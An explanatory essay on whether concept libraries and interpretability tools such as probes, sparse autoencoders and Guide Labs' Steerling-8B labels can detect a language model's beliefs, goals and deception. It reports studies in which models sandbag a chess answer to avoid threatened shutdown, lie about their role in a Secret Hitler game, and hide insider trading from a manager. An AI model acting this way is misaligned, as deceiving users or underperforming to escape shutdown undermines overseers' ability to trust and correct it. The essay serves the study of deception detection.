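# Can topic-level concept libraries represent a language model's intentions, beliefs and deception?

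## Topics, states and the tools that read them

A concept library is a fixed list of named concepts that researchers use to label text or patterns inside a language model, an AI system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most entries in the largest libraries are topics, such as "orbital mechanics" or "insider trading", and a passage gets one of these labels when that is its subject. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a library of 33,732 labels built into it.

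Safety researchers want to know what a model believes, what it is aiming at, whether it suspects it is being tested, and whether it is lying to its user or flattering them. These are states, meaning conditions of the model itself, regardless of what its text is about. Much of the difficulty starts because a topic and a state can have the same label on a list of concepts. For example, "deception" could refer to text about deception or to a model that is deceiving its user.

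Nobody can look up a model's states in its design, because engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). To find out whether a model has a certain goal, we must infer it from the model's behaviour or look for it in the model's internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these computations.

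### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the next steps with the text "The cat sat on the". At first, the vector for "sat" carries information about that word alone. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens, so it may come to encode that the cat did the sitting. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations, and h usually stands for the activation at one layer and one token. Activations last only while the model is processing a text, whereas its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one text to the next.

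Many tools for reading activations assume that a concept can be a direction in activation space. In the classic example, from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. Researchers dispute how widely this idea applies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the strong claim that every feature in a network is a direction from the weak claim that some are. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one layer of one model is poor evidence about other concepts or models.

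A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a direction. Researchers collect examples whose labels they know, record h for each, and fit the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b shifts the total. The sigmoid function converts that total into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88 and −2 becomes about 0.12. Geometrically, w is the direction, and the probe measures how far h points along it. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by drawing complicated boundaries that match no direction in the model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a linear probe for this reason.

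The choice of label matters as much as the choice of probe. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a small model on records of moves in the board game Othello, then probed its activations for the state of the board. Probes for "black piece or white piece" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. The activations already contained the information when the first probes did poorly, but the researchers had not thought to try the second pair of labels.

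A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an Othello model that has no representation of the board. A powerful enough probe might still recover the list of moves from the model's activations, learn the rules of the game during its own training, and compute the board from these. To rule this out, researchers edit the activation so that the probe reads "white" on a square where it used to read "black", then check whether the model's next moves suit the altered board, as they did in the Othello experiments.

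When such edits aim to change what a model does, they are called steering. A common method uses two contrasting groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Researchers average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction d. While the model writes, they replace h with h + αd, where α sets the strength of the edit, and the remaining layers compute from the altered vector. The weights do not change. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that the same direction can be used as a classifier, by projecting h onto it, or as a steering vector, by adding it to h. In both uses, d reflects everything that differs between the two groups. If the dishonest answers are also longer, d may partly represent length.

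### Features without labels, and labels before training

Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses that vector to rebuild the original activation. Each entry of the long vector is a feature with its own direction. Because only a few features may be active at once, each tends to represent something specific, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents as the method's main attraction. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 of them were active at a time. One was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about almost nothing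 else.

Features come without names, and there are millions of them, too many to label by hand. So researchers show another language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a short description, which becomes the feature's automatic label. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has the label "references to the concept of deception or lies", written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. This label may accurately describe some passages, but it doesn't show whether the feature does anything when Llama itself lies.

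A concept bottleneck reverses the order and fixes the names before training begins. The network must first turn its input x into scores c for a list of human-chosen concepts, then compute its output y from those scores (x → c → y). Training jointly pushes c towards the correct concept labels and y towards the correct output. If the last step is linear, every prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts, and anyone can see which ones contributed. No list covers everything, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck discards useful information outside the list. Designers therefore often add a side channel to carry the rest. This recovers performance, but a state missing from the list could then influence the output through the side channel without being named.

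### How to score a detector

A detector scores each example, and there are several ways to summarize how good the scores are. Suppose a probe for lying gives four lies scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and ten honest answers scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

AUROC is the chance that a random lie outscores a random honest answer. The lie scores higher in 34 of the 4 × 10 = 40 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold between "lie" and "honest", which makes it popular for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales.

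Using the detector requires choosing a threshold. At 0.55, the probe flags three of the four lies, a true-positive rate of 75%, and two of the ten honest answers, a false-positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, here (75% + 80%) / 2 = 77.5%. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one group is larger. A detector that never flags anything would be right on ten of these fourteen answers, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

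The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures the share of lies a probe catches when its false alarms are limited to a rate the operator can tolerate. If the limit is 10%, the probe may flag one honest answer, so the threshold has to rise above 0.70 and the probe catches two of the four lies. With no false alarms allowed, it catches one. Published work often sets the limit at 1%, but even that is high for a widely used system because it allows 10,000 false alarms per million honest answers. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still catch few lies at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable.

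### What a text is about and what its author is doing

An encyclopedia article on perjury can discuss lying without containing a lie, and a lie can be about any topic. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give an example with a chess puzzle. When the prompt described the model as a strong player, the model chose the move that leads to checkmate. When the prompt warned that a rating above 1,200 would mean permanent shutdown, the model chose a worse move, Bg7, and stuck to it after the user asked whether this was the best move it could have made. The researchers count that answer as a lie, although it consists of three characters of chess notation and a weak player could give it in good faith.

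As with chess moves, no label on a multiple-choice answer alone, however fine-grained, could separate deception from an honest mistake. In one of the tests in *Telling FIBS* (2026), the researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the model picks the same letter every time. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards a different letter. If a model that answered B all ten times now answers C, they treat the C as deceptive. The same C would be an honest mistake from a model that thought C was right all along.

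In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) distinguishes conceptual from propositional interpretability. Conceptual interpretability aims to find which concepts a system is using, such as *cat*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Propositional interpretability aims to find the system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it, intending it, giving it a 50% probability or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers hopes for systems that would keep a running log of a model's attitudes, which he calls thought logging.

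A list of active concepts does not determine which proposition a system is representing. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The proposition also does not determine the system's attitude towards it. A system might represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group because it believes this, because it has this as a goal, or because it is working through an "if … then" argument. Only the goal would make the system itself a threat to that group.

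A direction in activation space may still stand for something other than a topic. Chalmers himself allows that some SAE features may correspond to whole propositions, or to attitudes such as uncertainty. He rules out a separate feature for every proposition because there are far too many, but safety researchers care about a fairly short list of states, and each of those could conceivably have its own direction. Whether such directions exist is an empirical question that can't be settled by looking at a feature's name.

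Some of the relevant states, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, are more like character traits than attitudes. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having that concept. A search for the feature that responds to talk of flattery might therefore miss cases where the model is flattering the user. Directions can also track states that aren't the model's own. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track whichever emotion is in play at a given token, whether it belongs to a character in a story, the user or the model. So a direction can track something much more specific than a topic and still provide little evidence about the model's own state.

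Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes from dispositional ones. An occurrent attitude is active at a given moment, as when someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia. A dispositional attitude can persist while inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would sit in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Every tool that reads activations is therefore limited to what a particular input brings out. If a model has a goal that matters only when it handles money, a probe run while it gives cooking advice may miss the goal.

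### Lies and strategic deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional four-part definition of lying, in which a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner still lied under this definition. A woman who saw her ex-boyfriend last night misleads without lying if she answers a question about him by saying, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks.

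Several philosophers have argued that a lie does not require an intention to deceive, and *Lying and Deception* discusses this dispute. Some research on language models also leaves out the intention and defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. "Lie" has that meaning here. This definition spares researchers from having to establish what a model wants its reader to think. But it also covers sentences that actors and novelists produce and believe to be false, which the traditional definition excludes because they are not intended to deceive anyone. When a prompt tells a model to play a dishonest character, the definition without intention leaves it unclear whether the model is lying.

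Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes a compulsive liar with no consistent purpose, and a model that flatters people merely because flattery was common in its training data. It includes someone who pursues a plan by misleading others using only carefully chosen truths.

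Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a scale from research on animals to show what "strategic" adds to "deception". A stick insect misleads birds by its appearance alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without thinking about its owner's beliefs. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice probably resembles the dog more than the poker player. Calling a behaviour strategic deception is therefore a claim about the beliefs and goals behind it, and a transcript seldom provides enough evidence to tell whether that claim is true.

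Sceptics reply that language models have no beliefs or goals to find, because beliefs and desires are mental states and a program that predicts text has no mind. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but they find it inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that goals require. Chalmers avoids the question of minds by proposing generalized attitudes, which keep only the explanatory role of beliefs and desires. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes the proposal more exact by requiring that the belief-like state and the goal-like state produce behaviour together, and that a change in either one alone be able to change that behaviour. A thermostat meets this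 condition, but a table does not. This makes it reasonable to talk about a model's beliefs and goals without settling whether it has a mind. But the condition is easy to meet, and meeting it does not establish that a particular direction in a particular model is a belief or a goal.

### Three questions for any detector

People often train lie detectors on two sets of responses, one from a model instructed to be honest and one from a model instructed to deceive. Each response is labeled according to the instruction, but models do not always obey. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that, with equal numbers of each instruction, the labels correctly identify whether the model lied at a rate of ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂], where d₁ is how often the model lies when told to be honest and d₂ is how often it lies when told to deceive. If a model never lies when told to be honest and lies 60% of the time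 when told to deceive, the rate is 80%, so a fifth of the labels are wrong about whether the model lied.

A deception detector can respond to something other than deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model was writing. It is less clear what other probes detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) interprets the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions as a direction for the intent to deceive, largely because a probe's performance depended far more on the wording of the instruction than on the subject matter of its training data. Yet in a control experiment in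 *The Truth Was Never Gone*, such probes could still distinguish the two instructions while the model processed filler text that made no claim. The score could reflect an intention to deceive that persists through the filler, or just a memory of having read the instruction.

A detector may work less well outside the setting that produced it. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise its own lies, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. The training tended to carry over to lies that were similar on the surface. Training on one sort of false claim of inability helped the model detect another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

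## A library of 33,732 labels built into a language model

Guide Labs, a company, tries to build language models that people can inspect. It began with a long list of concepts, whereas a probe looks for one state at a time. Its Atlas pipeline produced the list and used it to label a training corpus. The company then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to pass its predictions through those labels. Because the labels are part of the model's computation, Steerling-8B is a strong test of what a concept library can represent.

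*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that Guide Labs built a new library because it found existing ones too crude or too narrow. Luo and colleagues (2024), for example, built a dictionary of 40,000 entries from the most frequent words in a collection of English texts and used GPT-4 to write sentences illustrating each word. Single words can't capture ideas that take several sentences to express. A dictionary like this also mixes up topics and states, because a sentence that illustrates the word "lie" will usually be about lying rather than a lie itself. Other lists cover only one task, such as sorting news articles into categories like sport and business.

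### From 6.6 million documents to one list

Atlas starts with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Long documents often contain several unrelated ideas, so the pipeline cuts them into chunks of consecutive sentences, each about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. This produces 44 million chunks.

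*Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) uses one of them, a summary of a Mesopotamian myth, as an example. The farmer Enkimdu and the god Dumuzi both want to marry the goddess Inanna. She prefers the farmer, her brother tries to talk her into marrying Dumuzi, and the two suitors argue.

Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tags each chunk by filling in a form. For web text, the form has fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details. The Enkimdu chunk gets the main tags "mythology" and "mesopotamian-mythology", the purpose tags "educational-information" and "mythological-summary", and minor tags that include "character-conflicts". Chunks get 10 to 15 tags on average. Guide Labs wanted as many tags as possible at this stage, because later steps can merge duplicates but can't recover an idea that has no tag. Mistral produced about 500 million tags, 14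 million of them unique.

An embedding model turns each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then groups the tags into clusters around shared centres. For example, "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" should end up together. The researchers tried between 100 and 100,000 clusters and chose 80,000, because using more took more computation and made the clusters only slightly more coherent.

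Some clusters grouped tags only because their spellings were similar, such as one that contained "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar". To filter these out, Mistral rated samples of tags from each cluster for coherence on a ten-point scale. A cluster stayed only if it scored at least 9 for tags near its centre, 8 for random tags and 7 for tags at its edge. This removed 17,443 clusters and left 62,557. Mistral then read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a short name and a one-sentence description. Many of these concepts were near-duplicates, so the pipeline merged those with the most similar names and descriptions, wrote a new name for each merged group, and repeated this until few duplicates remained, which left a little over 33,000 concepts.

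Five of the tags on the Enkimdu chunk ended up in these concepts:

| Tag | Concept |
|---|---|
| mythology | Mythological narratives |
| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies |
| god-relationships | Divine being classifications |
| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures |
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes |

The story is about two characters who want the same thing and a third who tries to change someone's mind. None of the concepts in the table records who wants what. The tag "goddess-suitors" at least implied that somebody wanted to marry the goddess, but "Divine Feminine Figures" no longer does.

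### An annotator that sees only positive examples

The full training corpus has 1.5 trillion tokens. To label it, Guide Labs trained a smaller model, the annotator, to predict concepts directly from a chunk. Its training examples come from the earlier steps. A chunk is a positive example of a concept if one of its tags belongs to a cluster that became that concept. The Enkimdu chunk is therefore a positive example of "Interpersonal disputes".

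Mistral listed concepts for each chunk but never recorded which were absent, so the Enkimdu chunk isn't a negative example of any concept. A concept for sibling relationships would suit it, because Inanna's brother intervenes, but Mistral might not have tagged it. Learning from such examples is called positive-unlabelled learning. Treating every missing label as a negative would penalise the annotator during training for applying correct labels that Mistral had missed.

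Guide Labs combined two loss functions to deal with missing labels. The first uses only the labels a chunk has. On its own, it would favor an annotator that gave every chunk every label, so the second discourages overconfident predictions of labels the chunk lacks. Missing labels also make measured precision, the share of predicted labels that are correct, too low, because a correct prediction counts as an error whenever Mistral missed the concept.

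The annotator chooses from 33,732 labels. About 33,606 are content concepts from the clustering. Guide Labs drew up the rest separately in short lists, with roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for "alignment-relevant" categories.

Guide Labs does not name the eight alignment labels. They might include deception or sycophancy, or they might cover only categories such as toxic language. Either way, the method of assigning them limits what they can mean. A language model read each chunk of text alongside the list and picked the relevant categories. If "deception" is on the list, a newspaper report about a fraud trial would probably get the label, but a lie that reads like an ordinary sentence probably would not.

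### Why the method produces topics

Guide Labs acknowledges that most of the library consists of topics that describe what documents are about. When the company mapped the concepts onto the Library of Congress Classification, a system for arranging books by subject, 38% fell under science, 15% under technology, 15% under social sciences and 8% under medicine. Analysis, geometry and algebra together account for more than 3,700 concepts. The company attributes these proportions to the training corpus.

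It would still produce mostly topics, though, because Mistral's tags describe a chunk of text and are based on that chunk alone. Suppose someone rewrote the Enkimdu passage to claim that Inanna had preferred Dumuzi all along, knowing this was false. The passage would be a lie, but every concept in the table would still fit, because the lie depends on the author's belief, which is not in the text.

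Clustering by meaning adds to the problem. Even if Mistral caught an author lying and tagged the chunk "deceptive", then tagged a chunk about fraud "deception", the embedding model would probably place the two tags close together, and they would become one concept. The annotator also favours content concepts that resemble the text in meaning, because it predicts them by measuring how closely a chunk's embedding matches each concept's embedding.

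Guide Labs also finished the library before it trained Steerling-8B, so it didn't base any label on a belief or goal found in the model's activations. A label might still come to track one during training, but Atlas includes no check for this.

### What the validation measured

To check the annotator, Guide Labs had Mistral rate each predicted label against its chunk on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The pass mark was 2, which Mistral's instructions define as "tangentially related". On 597,000 chunks held out from training, the predicted labels averaged 2.94, and 95.5% of the chunks had an average label rating of at least 2. Monson and colleagues had earlier reported a success rate of about 97%, but on chunks used to train the annotator.

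The 95.5% figure is the share of chunks that passed, not the share of labels that were right. A chunk with four labels rated 4, 2, 1 and 1 would pass, even though two of those labels do not belong there at all. The builders deliberately set a low threshold to keep minor details. This does little harm for topics, since a passage that mentions Saturn in passing has some connection to astronomy. It is a bigger problem for deception, because a passage with a slight connection to lying is usually not a lie.

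Mistral also wrote the tags, judged the clusters and named the concepts, so it may have the same blind spots when it rates the labels. In small samples from the earlier stages, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which is somewhat reassuring. A more serious problem is that Mistral rated only the labels the annotator predicted, so its ratings don't cover labels the annotator missed. Guide Labs also doesn't give separate results for the eight alignment labels.

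The researchers also ran a study to find out whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept c, they listed the words w that are unusually common in its chunks, which they measured as

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If a word has a probability of 2% in chunks with the concept and 0.1% overall, its lift is 20. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name 100 concepts. They rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names taken from similar concepts.

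This is good evidence that Mistral can name a cluster at least as well as a person can. However, the raters judged only whether a name fitted a set of words, and a state such as deception need not have any characteristic words. For example, no word list could have shown that the chess move Bg7 was a lie.

### How Steerling-8B uses the labels

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, up to 64 in a block, instead of always writing the next one. Like most language models, it computes a vector h at each position. Normally h would go straight to the output layer, which multiplies it by a list of weights W_y to get a score, or logit, for each possible token y. A higher logit makes the token more likely. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

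h = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ comes from the library. For each label i, the model computes an activation k_i between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the label's learned direction vector K_i. k̂ is the sum of these products. The part û is computed the same way but uses 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no names when training begins. The residual ε is what the other two parts leave over. In the finished model, at most 32 library labels and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

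Because the output layer is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose h is (3, 1) and the weights for the token "risk" are (2, 1), so the logit is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If h is the sum of (1, 0) from a label called "Investing", (1, 1) from a discovered concept and (1, 0) from the residual, these parts contribute 2, 3 and 2 to the logit. Setting the label's activation to zero while holding the other parts fixed would lower the logit by exactly 2, whereas detecting a concept with a probe doesn't guarantee that removing it would change the logit by a known amount.

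Guide Labs built the labels into the model with a modest loss in performance. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%, but they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

The arithmetic is exact, but that doesn't make the labels' names accurate. In the example, the label's share would still be 2 if its name were "Gardening". The three parts always add up to h, however badly the labels fit, because the residual is whatever is left over.

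The names get their meaning from training. The annotator labels whole chunks, so the model has to learn which tokens a label applies to. During training, it combines a label's activations on the tokens of a chunk into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the annotator gave the chunk that label and towards 0 if it did not. The loss for Steerling-8B therefore treats missing labels as negatives, which Guide Labs took care to avoid when it trained the annotator. As a result, the model learns to miss concepts that the annotator missed.

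A label can also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from Guide Labs, a "sports" label also carries information about gender. Its share of the logit would be correct, but someone who read only the name would not know that gender was involved. A topic label in Steerling-8B could in principle carry information about one of the model's states in the same way.

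To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own label activations with the annotator's labels during the main training run. It also used Mistral to rate how well each label's name matched the tokens that its direction promotes most. In a smaller model, the average rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when Guide Labs phased out the replacement early, and reached about 3.7 when it kept the replacement for half the time. The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.77. This rating also tests vocabulary, so a "deception" label could score 5 by promoting "lie", "fraud" and "fake", even if it stayed inactive whenever the model lied.

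In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks the model whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends spreading the risk. For one chunk of its answer, the largest contributions come from "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These labels seem reasonable, but they would be equally reasonable if the model were repeating advice that it represented as false, or nudging the user towards a particular fund.

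Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announces a platform, built on Steerling-8B, where people can use the concepts to "explore how the model reasons". That wording goes further than the decomposition supports, because the contributions only show which concepts made certain words more likely at the last step, after 32 layers of computation had produced h. The company's researchers say in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that they do not claim to make the entire model understandable.

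Changing a label's activation in *Steerling-8B* changes the logits by a known amount, so the labels have a causal effect at the last step. In a forum post about the model, a sceptic suggests that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the labels have no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, but it has more force if "decision" refers to earlier computation. The layers could produce a misleading answer, and the labels could then accurately reflect the subject of that answer.

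### Cutting harmful outputs from 80% to 29%

The most direct evidence that the labels matter for safety comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which tested Steerling-8B on prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes requests about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The model gave harmful responses to 80% of the prompts. Editing its concept activations reduced the rate to 29%, a bigger improvement than the researchers got from fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples.

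The edits combined two methods. In suppression, researchers identify the concepts active during a harmful response and turn them down. In response steering, they record the concept activations for a sentence such as "I cannot help with that" and impose them on the model when it answers a different prompt.

Response steering does not require the model to recognise harm. In the company's demonstration, it turns an answer about making explosives from household materials into a refusal. Someone has already decided that the model should refuse this prompt, and the same activations would presumably produce the same refusal if the user had asked for something harmless, such as a recipe.

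Suppression appears to act on subject matter. Guide Labs explains that suppressing a concept pushes h away from the concept's direction and lowers the logits of the tokens that the direction promotes. For a concept about publishing, these tokens include "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin". Suppressing a concept about explosives would make it harder for the model to write about explosives, whether the person asking was planning an attack or studying for a mining exam.

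Testing suppression on harmless questions about the same subjects would help settle this. If it blocked those too, it would be acting on the subject. Otherwise, it might be acting on something closer to harmful intent. Guide Labs does not report such a comparison or identify the concepts it suppressed. It also gives a single figure for the two methods, so the imposed refusals could account for most of the fall to 29%.

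The way Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to respond to steering also ties the labels to subject matter. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts in a test never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model towards them. Guide Labs then added a short phase of training that rewarded the model, when steered towards a concept, for activating the matching label and giving more probability to words with high lift for that concept. By this standard, steering towards "deception" works if the model starts using words that are common in texts about deception, which it could do in an honest essay on fraud.

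### Purposes, tones and discovered concepts

The library probably covers more than subject matter. Guide Labs wanted it to include tone, formality and communicative intent, and the form that Mistral filled in had fields for purpose and tone. The purpose tags went into the same pool as the others, so some probably remain among the content concepts. "Research reporting", for example, was one of the most frequent tags. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives "politeness" and "apology" as examples of labels, and an apology is something an author does. Steerling-8B is the author of the text it writes, so a purpose label that is active while it writes might seem to describe the model's own purpose.

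Mistral had to infer each purpose from the text, which weakens this argument. It tagged the Enkimdu chunk as educational because the chunk reads that way, and it would have used the same tag if the author had made up the myth to mislead students. A model that learns from such tags will associate the label with educational-sounding text, and its own false explanations will sound educational too. Similarly, an "apology" label should respond to both sincere and insincere apologies.

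Purpose labels could still show that a model has drifted from explaining a product to selling it, if the change is visible in the wording. But they describe a text's apparent purpose, and a deceptive text hides its author's real purpose. Tone labels have a similar limit. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* gives "analytical" and "clinical" as examples, and a model can flatter someone in an analytical tone by arguing carefully for whatever that person already thinks.

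The discovered concepts give the builders a stronger reply, because nobody chose them by reading documents. They are trained to reconstruct what remains of h after the labelled concepts are removed, and training also penalizes overlap with the information the library labels already carry. If Steerling-8B represents something like "this user is wrong but wants me to agree", and the library has no label for it, a discovered concept could capture it.

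Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of the model's discovered concepts. They include British spelling, "you" in six languages, numbers written out as words, typing errors and broken Unicode (text that a computer has garbled). These concepts extend the library beyond topics in the usual sense, but none of them is a belief or a goal.

That may partly result from how the researchers name the concepts. They find the tokens that a concept promotes most and look for a common theme. This works well for British spelling, which has an obvious set of words. Suspicion of being tested might affect different words in every conversation, so a concept that tracked it could promote tokens with no common theme and look like noise. To find it, researchers would need to compare its activations in conversations where the model did and did not suspect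 a test.

The directions of the 101,196 discovered concepts also span at most 256 of h's 4,096 dimensions, because Guide Labs builds them all from 256 shared directions to save parameters. Anything outside those 256 dimensions that the library labels don't capture has to go into the residual, which has no named parts.

The version that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual. Guide Labs included one in Steerling-8B because a smaller model did much worse without it. The smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 31% without a residual, compared with 36% with one. In Steerling-8B, library labels and discovered concepts together supply 87.6% of the total size of the logit contributions, and the residual supplies the rest. Guide Labs does not report how much of that 87.6% comes from the 33,732 library labels,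 which were named before training.

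## Features named "deception" while a model lies

Guide Labs has not reported whether any of Steerling-8B's labels becomes active when the model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran a test of this kind on sparse autoencoders, whose features get their names after training. Language models played a game that rewards lying, and most features with names like "deception and betrayal" were not active during the lies.

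### The game

The researchers adapted their game from Secret Hitler, a party game of hidden loyalties. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. In each round, the players nominate a candidate for President, give speeches and vote. The Fascists win as soon as the Leader becomes President, and the Liberals win if this doesn't happen within ten rounds.

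The model starts from a script of five finished rounds and most of a sixth, in which it is the Fascist Leader and the current candidate. Two players ask it outright which side it is on, and one warns that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming President can pardon any offence. The model then writes its speech. It will probably lose if it admits its role, but it may win immediately if it claims to be a Liberal.

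All 38 models lied at least once. Claude Opus 4, for instance, announced that it would answer "directly and honestly" and then said it was a Liberal. All six models tested with the teams renamed Snails and Slugs also lied. But lying at least once is a weak criterion, since the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was a Liar.

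The prompt also includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the results cannot show that models lie spontaneously. Whether a bluff in a game is a lie is also debatable. The model has read that it is the Fascist Leader, so it has information that contradicts its claim. But it may represent the speech as a move in a game, in which case a feature that tracked deception could reasonably stay inactive.

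### Silent features and failed steering

The researchers studied Google's Gemma 2 using GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs, and searched the feature names for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". The features "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The researchers did not compare its activity during lies with its activity during honest speeches in the same game, so it may have been responding to the hidden roles in the script rather than to the lying.

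The deception features were also mostly inactive on transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, hides its insider trading from its manager. Gemma was only reading what GPT-4 had written, so the result suggests that the features are poor detectors of deceptive text, but it is not evidence of what happens in Gemma when Gemma lies.

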